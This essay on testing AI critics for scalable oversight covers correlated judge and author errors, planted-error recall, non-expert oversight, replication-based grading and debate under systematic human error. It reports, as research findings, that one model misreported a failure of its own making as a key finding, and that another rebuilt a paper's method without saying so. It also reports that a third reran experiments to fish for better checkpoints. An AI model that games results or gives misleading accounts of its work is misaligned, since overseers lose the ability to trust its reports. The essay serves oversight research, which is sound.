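If two critics each miss 100 of 1,000 errors, a tester who assumes that their misses are unrelated will expect about 10 errors to escape both. But if the critics tend to miss the same errors, many more might escape both, such as 55.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A likely reason is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

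In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them, and question difficulty explained little of this. But the study measured similarity on multiple-choice tests, and the models are now about two years old. It also doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a more recent test of 20 models, in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce a model's preference for its own work and can increase it.

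A critic's score on planted errors could be too high if the critic shares blind spots with the model that wrote the report. The model's natural errors are often claims it would rate as correct, so a critic with the same blind spots will tend to miss them. The critic will tend to catch a planted error, because a person has replaced the model's text with something the model was unlikely to write. The effect should be strongest for misunderstandings, since critics can still catch an author's slips on a second reading.

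### Work that Epoch AI graded by hand

Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on work that people can still judge. They gave the models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand, using the standard they expect of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

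In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These faults are hard to plant because a report based on a first attempt, for example, may contain no false sentence. To notice the flaw, a reviewer would have to imagine the better report that a second attempt might have produced.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A critic with that preference could approve weak reports by models like itself, and measuring its recall on errors planted by people would not reveal the problem.

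*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a conceptual flaw that arose naturally in an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff recognised the mistake because they run such experiments themselves, but superhuman work might have no graders with that kind of experience.

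### Letting models write the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs that are more like natural ones, but left this to future work. Other researchers have since had models plant errors in papers, though mostly without training them for the task. A model might plant mistakes that no human tester would think of, including the "alien" ones that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

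Someone must confirm that each planted error is actually an error. In *FLAWS*, researchers checked a sample of the model's edits themselves, which they could do because people had written the papers. For superhuman work, the check can sometimes be automatic. A tester can run a program she has altered, and Lean's kernel may reject a proof she has altered. A plan for teaching reading has no such check, so she would probably have to ask another model.

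Using a model to certify planted errors could reward critics for sharing that model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 edits, of which 80 do damage and 20 are harmless. The certifying model labels 72 of the damaging edits and 10 of the harmless ones as errors, so the answer key contains 82 "errors". A critic that shared the certifying model's mistakes could report all 82 and score 100%. A better critic that reported the 72 real errors and ignored the 10 harmless edits would score 88%.

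A capable critic might also notice that the work has been edited without finding the error itself. McAleese and colleagues trained models to guess whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with size. Testers can control for this by having the model that plants the errors make harmless edits as well, as long as they can tell which edits are harmless. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer would not check, so testers may not see what gives the edits away.

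### Non-experts who oversee a model

Testers can imitate the gap between people and a superhuman author by choosing overseers who know less than the available experts. The overseers judge a model's work with some form of help, and the testers check those judgments against the experts' answers. For instance, parents could review the reading-club trial with a critic's help, and the testers could compare their verdicts with those of specialists in trial design.

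In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this with multiple-choice questions. McAleese and colleagues report that people working with a model answered exam questions and questions about written passages more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Researchers later had AI models debate the answers to questions about short science-fiction stories that the human judges had not read. Judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

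McAleese and colleagues regarded the short stories as a toy setting and moved on to real code. They gave programmers CriticGPT's comments to edit, delete or add to. The resulting reviews were more complete than those the programmers wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the reviews CriticGPT wrote alone.

These experiments test the whole oversight process, including whether people believe a critic when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. They don't require planted errors, because they can use the model's own mistakes.

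But the experts still have to recognise the mistakes. If they share a false belief with the model, the answer key will contain it, and an overseer who doubts it will lose marks. The stand-in gap may also be easier to close. A judge who has not read a story can learn what happened from a quotation, and a parent can learn in a few minutes what a lottery is for. Bowkis and colleagues, however, expect some AI arguments to depend on concepts that people don't have.

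A tester could learn more by giving the same critic to specialists, students and schoolchildren and measuring how quickly its help loses value as the overseers know less. If it helped all three groups equally, she would have some reason to expect it to help specialists with work somewhat beyond human ability. Critiques did not significantly help people in the test with difficult programming puzzles, so this experiment could well find a point at which the critic stops helping.

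### Errors discovered after the critic's training

A tester can also use natural errors that people discovered after a critic's training data ended. For example, a critic whose data ended in 2025 could review Aletheia's answer to Erdős-75, because experts explained the misstatement in 2026. The critic can't have memorised the explanation, and the error may be of a kind that nobody had described when developers trained the critic.

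Such tests can go out of date quickly. One example is a test that Epoch AI built for AI models working as researchers rather than critics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. After adjusting for speed, the better result achieved 15% of the recent paper's improvement.

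Before the write-up was ready, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. One, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. It didn't mention the paper, but it had searched the project's files for the method's abbreviation. A critic could similarly appear to discover an error it had read about, and the tester might need a record of the critic's work to detect this.

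Developers could avoid the wait by training a critic only on old texts. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a similar test of invention. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that he wants to know whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

A test of criticism could use the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Bowkis and colleagues cite it as a case where a whole field's judgement was wrong. Developers would train a critic on texts from before 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley published an experiment that counted against the aether. They would then ask the critic to review papers that assumed the aether existed. The critic would only have to identify the evidence for the aether as weak, whereas Hassabis's model would have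 to produce a better theory.

The tester would need controls, because a critic that flagged every idea would flag the aether too. She could include papers based on ideas that later physicists kept, such as the conservation of energy. She would also have to exclude modern prefaces and footnotes from the training texts. She would have to ask for a general review, since a question about the aether would give the answer away. Even then, the critic might do badly only because there was too little old text to train it well.

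Both versions can include errors that nobody had conceived of at the time, which no planted-error test can do. But they can't include errors that people still haven't recognised, so a critic's score is the same whether it finds those errors or misses them.

### Asking outsiders to plant errors

A tester can extend her catalogue of errors by asking people who don't share her assumptions to plant some without telling her team what they are. For example, a teacher who has heard pupils recite a page from memory might wonder whether a speech-recognition program had memorized the passage too.

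How much the outsiders add depends on how differently they think from the tester. Suppose the tester's catalogue and the outsiders' each cover 60% of natural errors. If the two are independent, together they cover 84% (1 − 0.4²). If the outsiders went to the same university as the tester and read the same textbooks, they may list much the same errors, and the total could stay close to 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues propose that the team hiding errors and the team looking for them record which errors escape, how serious those are and which review procedures work best. Escaped errors are the most useful for a catalogue because they show where the review is weak. An outside team rewarded for each serious error that gets past the critic would have a reason to look for unusual ones.

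An AI model from another company can also act as an outsider, but Goel and colleagues' findings suggest it may be less independent than it appears. Human outsiders may think differently from the tester and the critic but be unable to follow superhuman work. They would still be useful for planting flawed framings. For example, a parent who can't follow the statistics in the district's plan may know that it schedules lessons when her child is at a hospital appointment, or that it aims for speed when the school wanted understanding.

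### Checking the consequences

People can see that a prediction has failed without understanding the argument behind it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, applied this principle to research by AI agents. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in another model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent would propose a training method, apply it for about half an hour and check the results on public benchmarks. The researchers chose these problems because they could use benchmarks to test whether a method worked, rather than rely on fallible human judges.

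The agents' best methods significantly reduced the bad behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. So people could check research by AI agents that outperformed experienced researchers, at least where a benchmark measured the result.

Testers could also grade critics by what later happens to the work they review. Suppose a critic reviews 100 studies, approves 50 and objects to the other 50. Independent teams then repeat all 100, and 5 of the approved studies and 20 of the others fail to replicate. The critic objected to 20 of the 25 failures, a recall of 80%. The tester can calculate this without knowing what was wrong with any of the studies, so the figure can include kinds of error that nobody anticipated. The critic may have objected for the wrong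 reasons, so the tester should also check that it does better than a critic that objects to half of the studies at random.

This method is only as good as the measurement, however. If another team repeated the reading-club trial with the same software, the software might invent the same words and produce the same result. A repeat would not expose the framing flaw either, because counting words per minute again would not measure understanding any better. Repeating a trial is better at exposing results due to chance. In Owen and Bye's test, both models had rerun almost identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Running the experiments again without selecting among the results would remove that advantage.

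Predictions can cover more than replication if they concern outcomes people care about. The district could ask the model how much its plan will improve pupils' answers to questions about their schoolbooks, carry out the plan in a few schools and compare the results with the prediction. If the plan failed, only those schools would have wasted a year. Bowkis and colleagues note that safety researchers can't try out a possibly dangerous model in this way. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well those predict its behaviour in the world. A critic would need to check that kind of judgement too.

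### Whether skill carries over to unknown kinds of error

Testers need to worry less about gaps in their catalogues of errors if a critic's skill at finding known kinds of error carries over to unknown kinds. CriticGPT's success on answers that were mostly not code is some evidence that it does.

Goel and colleagues provide more indirect evidence, from experiments in which a larger model learned from a smaller model's imperfect answers. Across 15 tasks, training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' average of 79.2%. Some of the questions that the teacher got wrong were ones the larger model could answer correctly when trained on the right answers. The larger model answered 71.9% of these correctly even when trained on the teacher's answers. A critic trained by people might similarly find errors that its trainers would miss.

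The gains were larger on tasks where teacher and student made different mistakes, which is another reason to worry if models are becoming more alike. The researchers could measure the improvement because they had the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade.

Testers can measure how well a critic trained on some known kinds of error finds others. They could train a critic on nine kinds of planted error, test it on a tenth, and repeat this with a different kind left out each time. If recall on the omitted kinds stayed close to recall on the others, testers could reasonably expect the critic to find some errors of kinds that nobody has listed. But people can recognise all the omitted kinds, and errors that people can't recognise may be harder for critics as well, especially critics that learned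 from people.

Others think such errors need separate treatment. Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, discuss debate, a method that researchers hope will help people supervise models more capable than themselves. One AI model, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. They divide the claim into smaller ones until the dispute depends on questions that a person can answer. Asking several people helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they all make the same mistake.

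They therefore also assume that people are wrong about at most a small fraction, ε, of the questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may replace any human answers he likes, up to that fraction. If both models had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob replaces. Suppose she argues that the reading club worked. If her case depends entirely on the software's word counts, Bob can replace the answer to "Did the software count correctly?" and defeat her. If stopwatch counts and a test of understanding also support her case, he may not be able to replace enough answers.

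The fraction of questions that people get wrong, ε, depends on which questions one counts. If people get 100 of 10,000 everyday questions wrong, ε is 1%. But if the debaters learn to steer their disputes towards those 100 questions, people could be wrong in most debates. Planted-error scores have a similar weakness, because a critic that catches 90% of the errors in a tester's mix may not catch 90% of those in the mix that a superhuman author produces.

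A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose correct answers nobody knows. The commenter also worried that all the questions about a narrow subject might amount to less than ε of the total. Bob could then replace every answer that mattered, and Alice would lose even when she was right. One respondent suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions, which might give more accurate answers to compare with. The respondent also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lowering it slightly, but conceded that this would set ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.
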